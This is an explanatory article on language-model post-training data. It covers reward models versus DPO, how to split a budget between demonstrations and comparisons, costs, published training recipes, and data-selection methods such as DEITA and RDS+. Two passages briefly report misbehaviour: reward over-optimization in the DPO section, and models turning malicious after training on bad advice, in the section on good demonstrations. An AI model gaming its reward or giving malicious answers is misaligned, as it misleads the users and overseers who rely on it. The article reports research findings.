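Most human comparison sets are collected in a way similar to the second row. The result suggests that a developer may gain more by giving annotators time and tools than by buying more quick judgements. However, these are benchmark scores for reward models, and a better reward model doesn't always lead to an equally large improvement in the assistant.

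### Reward models and DPO

A reward model and DPO can train on the same comparisons but benefit from different amounts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that in each round, Llama 3's reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far, while DPO mainly used the latest batches. Neither used pairs in which the answers were too similar.

Old comparisons can still help train a reward model to recognize what makes one answer better than another, so the reward model's training set grows as new comparisons are collected. But DPO gains little from correcting mistakes the assistant no longer makes, and Meta used recent batches for it because their answers were closer to what the current model would write.

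A reward model also lets a fixed number of comparisons support more training, because it can score answers to prompts that nobody has labelled. But more prompts can't make up for what the reward model failed to learn from those comparisons. Hou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter assistant with reinforcement learning on more than 200,000 prompts. Its reward rose throughout, but its results in maths and programming improved quickly at first and then barely changed. Larger assistants gained less from the same 32-billion-parameter reward model, with the average gain on reasoning tasks falling from 4.4 points for the 9-billion-parameter assistant to 1.9 for one with 200 billion.

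DPO can over-optimize even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred the answers of models trained with DPO and similar methods. As the models moved further from the reference model, this win rate followed the formula Gao's team had found for reinforcement learning. A developer using DPO therefore also has to limit how far the model moves.

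When human labels are the main expense, the evidence favours training a reward model. Asghari and colleagues tried several online methods that updated the assistant directly from the comparisons. The best of these did somewhat better than offline training, but much worse than their online method with a reward model. This agrees with the earlier summarization experiments, in which DPO worked better on new answers ranked by a reward model than on the original human comparisons. Meta combined the two approaches for Llama 3. It used a reward model to select the best of 10 to 30 answers to each prompt for SFT, then used DPO to train the resulting model on recent human comparisons. Meta also tried PPO for the last step, but found that DPO needed less computing power and gave better results, especially at following precise instructions.

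## How should a fixed budget be split between the two kinds of data?

A developer starting from a base model should probably buy about a thousand demonstrations first, then spend most of the remaining money on comparisons. This advice comes from experiments that taught small models one skill at a time. Recent open assistants, however, were trained on many more demonstrations than comparisons. Models now generate both kinds of data, and SFT is used for purposes it did not serve in 2023.

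### The budget study

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, studied the question directly with more than 1,000 training runs. They set budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples and tried five splits of each, with demonstrations making up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the examples. They trained the models with SFT on the demonstrations and then with DPO on the comparisons. Most runs used Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 7B, and they repeated the experiment on smaller models from both families.

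Each run trained and tested a model on one task: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions or solving grade-school maths problems. Within each task, both kinds of data came from people or both came from models, so differences between human and machine writing could not distort the result. The team used different prompts in the two stages because reusing prompts had given worse results in early experiments.

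With fewer than about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, splits with more comparisons did better, and one demonstration for every three comparisons was often the best ratio. In maths, even the best split was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

On every task except following precise instructions, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them for SFT, worked about as well as training on 20,000 with three quarters for SFT. The smaller set had 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons, and the larger one had 15,000 and 5,000. On these tasks, the 13,750 extra demonstrations made no visible difference after DPO. In maths, this may be partly because the demonstrations were GPT-4o's solutions to only about 7,500 problems, so a set of 15,000 had to repeat many problems.

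### How much the exact split matters

A follow-up from September 2026 makes the choice look less delicate. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, used the same four tasks and the same five splits, with models of up to 14 billion parameters and budgets of up to 15,000 examples. They looked for every split that came close to the best one. If $P(r)$ is the model's score when a share $r$ of the budget goes to SFT, the near-best splits for a tolerance $\varepsilon$ are those with

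$$P(r) \ge (1 - \varepsilon)\,\max_{r'} P(r')$$

On most tasks, 55% to 75% of the possible range of splits scored within 10% of the best result. A developer could often move half the budget from one kind of data to the other and stay within that margin.

This is compatible with the finding that a good split can be worth four times as much data, because scores rise slowly with data. On the curve for Llama 3 8B in grade-school maths, accuracy grows with the number of demonstrations to the power 0.13, so a 10% drop in accuracy is equivalent to losing more than half the data, and a 5% drop to losing about a third. A split can therefore score close to the best and still waste much of the budget.

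The tolerance also makes an even split look safer than it is. In tests by Wang and colleagues, spending half the budget on each kind of data came within 5% of the best score in 20% of cases for Llama models on helpfulness, 40% for Llama on precise instructions and 60% for Qwen on precise instructions.

They recommend trying all five splits on the smallest model in a family, keeping those that score within 5% or 10% of the best, and using the middle of that range for the large model. In their tests, the split chosen this way scored within 5% of the large model's best 94% of the time. Testing five splits on a 1-billion-parameter model cost roughly two dollars in computing, about the same as one run on an 8-billion-parameter model.

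However, the developer has to run this test at the full budget. For a budget of 10,000 examples, testing the all-demonstrations and all-comparisons splits requires 10,000 of each, so anyone who buys the data for the test has already spent twice the budget. The method is useful to a developer who already has plenty of both kinds of data, or who can use a similar public dataset for the test, but it doesn't help a developer with no data decide what to buy first.

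Wang and colleagues also report that larger models tolerate a wider range of splits. Part of this comes from how they define the range, since 10% of a high score is a bigger margin than 10% of a low one. When they used a fixed margin instead, the trend mostly held for Qwen models but reversed for Llama models in maths. Qwen2.5 7B had a wide range on helpfulness because training hardly helped, raising its score from about 2.0 to only about 2.3 with the best split.

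### The cold-start problem

Using the whole budget for preference data is consistently a bad choice. When Raghavendra and colleagues ran DPO on base models without SFT, small models improved little or not at all on any task. Larger ones eventually learned to summarize and follow instructions, but made only modest progress in maths. Using a tenth or less of the budget for SFT first largely solved this cold-start problem, improving results on tests such as grade-school maths by 15% to 20%.

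The team read 50 answers from several versions of Llama 3.1 8B to find out what went wrong. One problem asked for the price of a pair of boots that cost $5 more than two pairs of heels combined. One pair of heels cost $33 and the other cost twice as much, so the boots cost $104.

| Training after the base model | Answer to the boots problem | Average length of 50 answers, in characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
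| None | 200 dollars, with no working | 289 |
| 1,000 demonstrations | Added the heels correctly, then subtracted 5 and answered 94 | 426 |
| 10,000 comparisons | Numbered steps that repeat the same sum and never reach an answer | 568 |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 comparisons | 104, with correct working | 446 |

The training answers averaged 457 characters, but the base model often replied with a single number or phrase, even when the instructions asked for numbered steps. DPO alone made the model write something that looked like reasoning, but the model rambled and did not learn the format. After a thousand demonstrations taught it the format, DPO could improve its reasoning.

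Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the failure to the reference model. DPO penalizes a model for moving away from its reference, and a base model that answers in one phrase would have to move far to work in steps. After a little SFT, the reference model already writes in steps, so DPO can improve the answers without moving the model far. To check this, they lowered $\beta$, which weakens the penalty, and ran DPO on the base model again. Maths performance improved only slightly, so the penalty is probably not the whole explanation.

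The way the team made the maths comparisons suggests another cause. Both answers in each pair came from a Llama 3.1 8B model already trained on 1,000 demonstrations, so most pairs probably had two answers in the right format. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-ratios, so a change that affects both equally cancels out. If both answers use numbered steps, the label marks which steps are better but does little to teach the model to use steps at all. Training on a demonstration raises the probability of the whole answer, including its format.

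This also means that the 1,000 demonstrations in the last row, besides teaching a format, brought the model close to the one that had written the comparisons, so the comparisons became nearly on-policy. Even the all-comparisons split depended on demonstrations, because someone first had to supply 1,000 of them to produce answers worth comparing. A developer with only a base model would also need them.

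### Reinforcement learning without demonstrations

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned mathematics without SFT. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained it by applying reinforcement learning directly to the company's V3 base model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The only rewards were for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places.

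The training method was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem and a program checks them. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its weight in training is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers that score above the group average more likely and the others less likely. If the base model solves a problem only when it happens to work in steps, this rewards working in steps, and more of the next group of answers will do so. DPO on a fixed set of pairs has no such feedback loop, because the model generates no new answers during training.

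GRPO still needs the model to get some answers right at the start. If every answer in a group is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that group. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time has about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 tries, but one that solves it 1% of the time has only a 15% chance. DeepSeek's base model was large and could already solve some hard problems, whereas the cold-start failures in the budget study were worst in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

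The costs also differ, because a program can label any number of attempts at a problem with a known answer for almost nothing. The developer pays for problems and computing rather than for labels. R1-Zero is therefore not a reason to skip demonstrations before DPO, or for tasks such as writing, where no program can check the answer.

DeepSeek itself went back to demonstrations. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for the final model, R1, the company began with thousands of demonstrations and then alternated between reinforcement learning and SFT:

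| Version | Latest training | AIME 2024 | Following precise instructions | Chat win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | SFT on thousands of demonstrations | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | SFT on about 800,000 demonstrations | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general use | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

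The small set of demonstrations made the model much better at following instructions than R1-Zero, but worse at mathematics. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to reason by writing programs. SFT taught the model an unfamiliar format, which lowered its average score from 62.9% to 48.1%. Reinforcement learning then added 29.9 points.

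Comparing splits requires training a model on each one to the end, because a low score after SFT does not prove that the developer bought the wrong demonstrations. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), models trained on varied examples, each seen once, scored about 5% lower after SFT than models trained on repeated examples, but nearly 6% higher after reinforcement learning.

How many demonstrations should come before reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. In an experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and competition mathematics, *SPEAR* (2026) got the best result by using 30% of the data for SFT, and results declined gradually above that share. Tasks that base models rarely manage may need more demonstrations. *InfoAgent* (2025), which describes a system that searches the web over many steps, argues that base models commonly lack this ability,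 so demonstrations have to teach more than a format. Half the papers covered in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of such systems, skipped SFT for simplicity. The others reported steadier and faster training with it, but the survey calls the best amount an open question.

### What each example costs

The budget study at first counted examples, which treats a demonstration and a comparison as equally expensive. Raghavendra and colleagues then collected some prices:

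| Who supplies the data | One demonstration | One comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 50 cents to 1 dollar | 67 cents |
| GPT-4o, February 2025 | 0.23 cents | 0.11 cents |

A demonstration cost 0.75 to 1.5 times as much as a comparison when people did the work, and about twice as much when GPT-4o did. The human prices come from papers published in 2021 and 2024, and the machine prices are what the team paid for its own maths data. GPT-4o's price for comparisons covered only the scoring, because a small Llama model had written the answers.

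Training was much cheaper than human data. Wang and colleagues estimated that computing cost between 0.002 and 0.03 cents per example, compared with 67 cents for a human example. Machine-made data is closer in cost to training, but still more expensive.

If a share $r$ of a budget $B$ goes to SFT, and the two kinds of data cost $c_S$ and $c_C$ each, the developer gets

$$n_S = \frac{rB}{c_S}, \qquad n_C = \frac{(1-r)B}{c_C}$$

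If a quarter of a 10-dollar budget goes to demonstrations at 0.2 cents each and the rest to comparisons at 0.1 cents each, it buys 1,250 demonstrations and 7,500 comparisons. If demonstrations cost ten times as much as comparisons, the same quarter buys 250 demonstrations.

Raghavendra and colleagues simulated budgets for training models on maths and on following precise instructions, with a demonstration priced at between one fifth and ten times as much as a comparison. Extra demonstrations were worth buying only when the budget was small or when they were much cheaper than comparisons. Otherwise, the best plan was to start with some SFT and then buy mostly comparisons.

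Wang and colleagues found that the exact split matters less as demonstrations become more expensive. They excluded the all-comparisons split from this analysis because it was consistently worse than the others. When they made comparisons twice as expensive as demonstrations, the range of near-best splits in maths shrank to a single split for the smallest model.

These prices for human data are too low for expert work. At 15 dollars an hour, 50 cents pays for two minutes, enough to write a sentence or two but not a worked solution to a hard problem. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the price of a fairly small contract for human comparisons at about 500,000 dollars. At 67 cents each, that would buy about 750,000 comparisons, more than half the number Meta collected for all of Llama 2, so vendors probably charge much more per comparison.

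The best split depends more on the relative time that demonstrations and comparisons take than on wages. Higher wages alone would not change it, because they raise both prices. Suppose an expert earns 100 dollars an hour and takes an hour to write a solution but 15 minutes to compare two. A demonstration then costs 100 dollars and a comparison 25, which favours comparisons. But if finding the error in a solution takes as long as solving the problem, the two cost the same and demonstrations become more attractive.

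Comparisons also have costs beyond the price per item. They become less useful as the assistant changes, so the developer has to buy them on a schedule. Lambert describes weekly deliveries over about six weeks, with many of the early batches thrown out for poor quality. A team whose model or training system isn't ready has to keep accepting comparisons of answers from models it doesn't trust. Demonstrations don't depend on the current model in this way, so a developer can buy them with less time pressure.

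### Limits of the budget experiments

All the models in the original study had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and each learned one skill at a time from data closely matched to the test. An assistant has to learn many skills at once. If each skill needed its own thousand demonstrations, an assistant with 30 skills would need about 30,000 before comparisons became the better use of the budget. That is close to the 27,540 demonstrations Meta collected for Llama 2, but neither study tested whether the threshold grows with the number of skills.

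The original study also used only offline methods, DPO and the related method KTO, with comparisons collected before training. Developers can get more from each comparison by collecting it on the model's latest answers, so comparisons might have done even better in a study that allowed this. The follow-up did include GRPO and found similar patterns, though with more noise.

A more worrying problem is that both studies used one learning rate and one value of $\beta$ for DPO throughout their main experiments. In October 2026, Mahadik and colleagues reported how much these settings matter for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, using Elo ratings, which put the results of pairwise contests on a single scale. The best and worst settings they tried were about 295 points apart, while the best gained only 176 points over SFT alone, so the worst left the model below its SFT starting point. Settings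 that worked well for one dataset or model size did not reliably work for another. Some splits in the budget studies may therefore have looked poor because the settings did not suit them. Wang and colleagues found the same broad trends in one task after doubling the learning rates or training for fewer passes. This is some reassurance, but it covers a much smaller range of settings.

### Ratios in real recipes

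Developers' own choices have changed a great deal since 2022:

| Assistant | Year | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 12,725 | Roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million | 16 to 94 comparisons per demonstration |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 27,540 | 1,418,091 | 51 comparisons per demonstration |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 2025 | 2,152,112 | 259,922 | 8 demonstrations per comparison |
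| Olmo 3 Think, 7B version | 2025 | 2,268,468 | 200,000 | 11 demonstrations per comparison |

From Llama 2 to Olmo 3 Instruct, the number of demonstrations per comparison grew about 400-fold, not counting the demonstrations used to train the Olmo 3 Think model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Instruct model's training started from the Think model after its SFT stage, because this raised the Instruct model's average score from 44.5 to 47.8. Counting both sets, the Instruct model learned from about 17 demonstrations for every comparison.

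The Llama 2 count also leaves out some demonstrations. It includes only those that people wrote, but Meta later trained the model on the best of its own answers, as chosen by a reward model. Those answers are demonstrations too, because the model was trained to imitate them. Part of the change in the table is therefore a change in what developers put in their published SFT sets.

### Why demonstrations now outnumber comparisons

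An obvious explanation is that models now write the demonstrations cheaply, which accounts for the size of the new sets. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the roughly 800,000 demonstrations used to train the model average 5,355 tokens each, which comes to 4.3 billion tokens. A person writing 1,000 words an hour would need more than three million hours to produce that much text.

But comparisons fell in price even more than demonstrations did, so cheaper demonstrations don't explain the ratio. At the prices above, GPT-4o made a demonstration 200 to 400 times cheaper and a comparison about 600 times cheaper. If price were all that mattered, developers would have bought relatively more comparisons.

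The change in what SFT teaches explains more. Mathematics and programming make up 75% of DeepSeek's demonstrations, and mathematics, programming and science make up 72% of the Olmo 3 Think set. Accuracy in these skills keeps rising with more examples. Llama 2's developers mainly wanted the model to converse in a helpful and safe manner, which takes far fewer examples.

The sources of demonstrations also improved relative to the model being trained. Meta stopped buying demonstrations after finding that Llama 2's answers were often as good as those its annotators wrote. The Olmo 3 developers took much of their reasoning data from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, strong reasoning models that a 7-billion-parameter model could still learn a lot from. For programming, they generated up to 16 answers to a problem and kept those that passed automatic tests. Filtering raises the cost of each demonstration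 kept, but also makes it more reliable.

Comparisons stopped helping sooner. Ettinger and colleagues trained a model with DPO on comparison sets of different sizes. Results on a chat test and a logic test improved up to about 75,000 to 100,000 comparisons, then levelled off or fell, while competition mathematics kept improving for longer. The team therefore tuned the number of comparisons, and would have gained little from buying two million.

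Reinforcement learning with checkable answers has also replaced some preference comparisons. Olmo 3 Think has a third training stage, after DPO, that uses about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, programming, precise instructions and chat. A program can check the answers in the first three areas, so the developer doesn't need anyone to judge which of two answers is better. Neither column of the table above includes these prompts.

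The comparisons still matter. After Olmo 3 Think had trained on 2.3 million demonstrations, more SFT on answers from a larger Qwen model made it worse, but training on comparisons that paired such answers with much weaker ones made it better. DPO raised its average on ten tests from 70.1 to 72.7, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 74.1. Without DPO, reinforcement learning reached only 71.9. The Instruct model gained even more from about 260,000 comparisons. For the 7-billion-parameter version, DPO raised the maths score from 65.1 to 79.6 and the win rate on a chat test from 21.8% to 43.3%.

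The recipes therefore fit the budget study better than their ratios suggest. In both cases, comparisons kept improving models after further demonstrations helped little. The Olmo developers reached that point only after millions of demonstrations because they were teaching many skills, including long reasoning, and could get the demonstrations cheaply.

### What people are still paid to do

As models took over most of the writing, human work shifted to tasks where a little of it affects a lot of data. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model then used their versions as examples to rewrite many more, and people checked the results. For the later set of 800,000 examples, a partly trained version of R1 supplied about 600,000 reasoning examples, and the developers kept only correct answers. Annotators also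 checked answers to general questions for which a model had added written reasoning.

According to Lambert, the main uses of human data besides comparisons now include writing prompts and creating tasks at the limit of what models can do. Prompts determine which subjects the model practises, and a hard problem with a reliable answer can be reused for thousands of attempts in reinforcement learning. Based on R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues similarly believe that the key to better reasoning is hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing, rather than large-scale human annotation.

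Where no program can check an answer, an expert can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for an AI judge to apply. For the maths comparisons in the budget study, GPT-4o scored every answer with a simple rubric. An answer got 5 points if the steps, result and format were all correct, 4 if only the format was imperfect, and 3 if the format was perfect but the steps or result were wrong. Writing a rubric for medicine or law takes much more knowledge, and a mistake in the rubric affects every answer the judge scores.

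People also still compare answers. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce these comparisons for the most popular models, but that nobody outside the companies knows what share comes from people rather than AI judges. Work in mathematics and programming is in such demand that developers have to book it weeks ahead. Many smaller teams avoid the expense by using AI judges or existing reward models.

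## What makes a set of demonstrations good?

A good set of demonstrations covers the kinds of prompts the model will meet, and its answers are correct and suit the tasks the developer cares about. Picking the hardest examples often works no better than picking at random. Training on a few thousand pieces of bad advice about one subject can teach a model wrong facts and also make it give malicious answers about other subjects.

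People tend to call all of this "quality", but the word covers several properties that can vary separately:

| Property | One way to measure it |
| --- | --- |
| Correctness | Run the code, compare the result with a known answer, or have someone check the facts |
| Fit to the wanted behaviour | Similarity to sample prompts and answers from the tasks the model is for |
| Difficulty | How improbable the model finds the answer, or how complex a judge finds the prompt |
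| Consistent style | Whether every answer follows one format |
| Coverage | Whether the set spreads over the same kinds of prompt as the whole pool of candidates |

A set of addition problems can be perfectly correct and cover almost nothing, and a hard legal question can come with a wrong answer.

### DEITA

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, built one of the better-known automatic selection methods, DEITA. They wanted to pick about 6,000 examples from a pool of 300,000, using scores for the complexity of the prompt and the quality of the answer. The method works as follows:

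1. Take 2,000 examples from Alpaca and have ChatGPT make each prompt harder five times in a row, for instance by adding constraints or reasoning steps. This gives six versions of each prompt.
2. Have ChatGPT rank and score the six versions side by side. When it scores prompts one at a time, it gives most of them similar scores.
3. Train a small LLaMA model to predict these complexity scores, so that it can score the whole pool cheaply.
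4. Do the same for answers, with ChatGPT improving each answer five times, to get a second model that scores quality.
5. Multiply the two scores for every example in the pool and sort the pool from highest to lowest.
6. Go down the list and turn each example into a vector using a language model. Add the example to the set unless it is too similar to one already there, and stop at 6,000.

An example with a complexity of 4 and a quality of 5 scores 20, so it ranks above one with a complexity of 6 and a quality of 3, which scores 18. For conversations, the method adds up the scores of the turns, so a conversation can rank highly partly because it is long.

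Liu and colleagues also tested each score separately. They used it to choose 6,000 examples, trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on them, and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers out of 10. They ran this test on the pool of 300,000 and on a weaker pool of 100,000 drawn from Alpaca, Dolly, Open Assistant and a collection of academic tasks.

| Rule for choosing 6,000 examples | Better pool | Weaker pool |
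| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Answers the base model finds least probable | 4.06 | 1.89 |
| Longest prompts | 5.89 | 4.00 |
| Longest answers | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Highest complexity score | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Highest quality score | 6.19 | 5.67 |

Both of DEITA's scores beat random selection, but in the weaker pool, taking the longest answers did almost as well as the quality score. Selecting answers for their improbability, a common measure of difficulty, did very badly because most of the selected answers were very short.

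Removing near-duplicates also beat random selection, by 0.35 points in the better pool and 0.34 in the weaker one. But the filter went through the examples in order of their complexity and quality scores, so this test didn't vary diversity alone. With all the steps combined, the model scored 6.46 on the better pool. As few as 3,000 selected examples gave about the same result as all 300,000, and the scores eventually fell as the selection grew.

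### Is selection better than chance?

A selection method has to beat a random sample of the same size to show that it chose well. Matching the full set with 1% of its examples is not enough, because small random samples can also do well. In *The Harder The Better* (2025), models of three sizes did better after training on a random 5% of Alpaca than on all of it. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026), a random 5% beat the full set by 1.12 points for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that several methods, including DEITA, beat the full set on nearly every test while using 10% of it. That result shows that the model could do without many of the examples in the full set, but it doesn't by itself show that the methods chose well.

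Many methods fail that test on large pools. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, chose examples from a pool of 5.8 million, far larger than those in earlier studies, and separately from a sample of 200,000 of them. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the chosen examples and averaged its scores on seven tests. The first two columns of this table show results when they chose a separate set of examples for each test, and the last column shows results when they chose one set for all seven.

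| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Least probable answers | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

IFD is another measure of difficulty. It divides the model's loss on an answer when it sees the prompt by its loss when it doesn't, so a high value means the prompt barely helps the model predict the answer. Both difficulty measures did worse than random selection, and a larger pool made them worse still, perhaps because it contained more strange examples that scored as difficult.

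RDS+ instead chooses examples by how well they fit the task the model is for. It starts with tens or hundreds of sample questions and answers from that task. It turns these and all the candidates into vectors, using the internal activity of the model that will be trained. It then cycles through the samples, adding the most similar remaining candidate for each, until the set is full. With 10,000 examples from the large pool, RDS+ scored 33.9 on grade-school maths, compared with 16.5 for balanced random selection. With 326,000 examples, it also beat the mixture that people had put together for Tülu 2, an earlier open assistant, which scored 49.5.

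The benefit depends on knowing what the model is for. Ivison and colleagues also tried RDS+ with sample questions from Arena Hard, a chat benchmark, in place of samples from the seven tests. With Llama 2 this did nearly as well, at 50.4. With the newer Llama 3.1 and a different pool, it scored 67.3, well below the 74.7 for balanced random selection, even though its score on the chat test was the highest of all. Selection also takes computing time that could be used to train on more random examples. When that time was counted, RDS+ was better than random selection only for sets of about 326,000 examples or more.

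Answers can also be chosen to fit the model that learns from them. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) keeps the prompts the same and, for each one, selects from several existing answers the one to which the base model assigns the highest probability. The opposite rule, choosing improbable answers, has given poor results, which is some indirect support for this approach.

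### Difficulty and coverage

In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) investigated why difficulty scores do so badly. They tested five scores on three multiple-choice datasets, using Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and random selection was consistently competitive and often the best. Their explanation is that difficult examples tend to resemble one another, so a set of them leaves out much of what the model has to learn.

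To measure this, they turned every example into a vector and sorted the vectors into clusters. If $P(j)$ is the share of the whole pool in cluster $j$, and $Q(j)$ is the share of the selected set, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two is

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

The divergence is zero when the set has the same proportions as the pool. If the pool is half maths and half chat, a set with 60% maths has a divergence of about 0.005, and a set with only maths has one of about 0.22.

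Random selection had the lowest divergence in every case. Across methods and set sizes, sets with lower divergence tended to give higher accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Pandia and colleagues note that this correlation doesn't prove coverage causes higher accuracy. They therefore tried selecting for coverage directly, by making as many clusters as they wanted examples and taking one example from each.

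On the multiple-choice sets, selecting for coverage did about as well as random selection, as expected if random samples of a uniform pool already have good coverage. The next experiment used 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a much more varied mixture. A model trained on the 5% selected for coverage scored 62.6 on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 61.2 for a random 5% and 62.2 for all 50,000. In programming, random selection did better at 5% (36.5 to 31.8) and coverage selection at 25% (40.2 to 37.5), but the full set was well ahead of both at 45.9. The paper's conclusion that coverage beats all the other methods on this mixture is too strong, because coverage doesn't win at every size and many of the differences are about a point.

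Poor coverage did far more damage. Training on the 1% of examples with the least probable answers gave a score of 11.5 on a reasoning test, compared with 47.4 for a random 1%. Taking the most difficult example from each cluster was no better than taking any example from it, so selecting for difficulty didn't help once the set had good coverage.

Other researchers have found that difficulty helps. In *The Harder The Better*, harder examples from Alpaca gave better results than random ones, especially in mathematics and physics. Alpaca is mostly short, simple requests, so choosing harder examples may mostly remove trivial ones. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* chose examples by their gradients, which describe how training on each one would change the model. With 5% of the data, this method beat random selection by 2.11 points for Llama 2 7B and by 1.04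 for the Qwen model. A sophisticated selection method can therefore be worthwhile, but the gains over random selection are modest.

### The longest answers

*Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) proposes an even simpler rule of taking the 1,000 examples with the longest answers. According to two AI judges, models trained on these beat those trained on either LIMA's hand-picked examples or the examples an OpenAI model had graded highest. AI judges often favour long answers, but the paper argues that this doesn't account for the whole advantage.

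Long answers may contain more to learn from. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. In Alpaca, the number of features a text activated had a correlation of 0.92 with its length. This is suggestive, though almost any measure of content would rise with the number of words. In the paper's tests, choosing the longest answers also did not always work best.

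*Boosting LLM via Learning from Data Iteratively and Selectively* (2024) compared several data selection methods on Alpaca and found that those that picked longer answers mostly produced better models. DEITA was one exception, since it picked the shortest answers of all but still did better than one other method. The other was the paper's own method, which rescores examples for complexity and diversity during training. It picked shorter answers than the method that selects the longest ones, and produced a better model. Selecting by length is therefore a good baseline that takes little compute, but some short examples are valuable too.

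### How Olmo 3's developers built their set

Developers of large open models combine automatic checks with experiments on whole groups of examples. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took most of their prompts from public collections and often replaced the answers. The largest groups in the Instruct set are 310,572 reasoning problems with answers that a program can check, 302,406 conversations from WildChat (a collection of real users' chats with an assistant), and 227,579 examples of using tools such as web search.

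For the Instruct set, the team replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. For the Think set, it found that many worked solutions in OpenThoughts3 broke off at the original limit of 16,000 tokens. It regenerated these with the same model and twice the limit, then dropped any that were still incomplete. When a prompt set precise requirements, such as a number of paragraphs, the team used a program to keep only the answers that met them.

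The team then removed examples with unclear licences, too much repetition, or references to other companies' models. It also sorted prompts by topic and cut back on useless ones, such as requests for images, which the model can't produce, and excess simple greetings. Finally, it removed examples that overlapped heavily with the test questions, so the model couldn't score well by remembering them.

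The team chose the Instruct mixture in the same way as the Think one, by adding up to 100,000 examples of one kind at a time to a fixed base mix of 100,000. These are some of the results, with an Olmo 2 model as the starting point:

| Added to the base mix | Average of eight tests | Competition maths | Programming | Precise instructions | Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 29.0 | 6.6 | 23.2 | 61.7 | 5.8 |
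| Maths | 29.3 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 54.0 | 5.4 |
| Programming | 28.7 | 6.9 | 26.8 | 57.3 | 5.8 |
| Precise instructions | 30.7 | 7.9 | 14.6 | 74.1 | 5.5 |
| WildChat conversations | 30.9 | 6.9 | 23.2 | 59.7 | 19.2 |
| Safety | 27.0 | 6.5 | 14.0 | 56.0 | 6.8 |

Each kind of data mainly improves the score on its own test, and often lowers the score on another. The average across the eight tests would have been a poor guide by itself. Adding safety examples lowers it by two points, but none of the tests measures safety, and the team kept the examples. The experiments also don't separate the effect of the data's content from the effect of its size, because every addition made the training set larger.

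For the Think set, adding only the verified answers from a collection called SYNTHETIC-2 improved scores on all nine tests and raised the average from 39.2 to 47.3. But replacing the programming examples in the base mix with the team's own, which had passed automatic tests, lowered the average from 39.2 to 36.9. Checking that answers are correct evidently doesn't guarantee that a set is better overall.

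The team's work on tools is also one of the few pieces of direct evidence about consistent style. The team put all tool descriptions and all the model's tool calls into a single format, and found this crucial for reliable behaviour. A program has to read each tool call, so a small variation can make the call fail. The finding may not carry over to ordinary prose, which tolerates much more variation.

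### Copying a stronger model

Other models wrote most of the answers in these sets. Gudibande and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can pick up its style without its ability. For instance, when Ivison and colleagues used IFD to choose 326,000 examples, the trained model's win rate on a chat test was 57.4%, higher than Tülu 2's 54.4%. But it scored only 17.0 on questions about a supplied passage, where balanced random selection scored 87.9. Ivison and colleagues link the high win rate to answers written by GPT models, which tend to help on that chat test.

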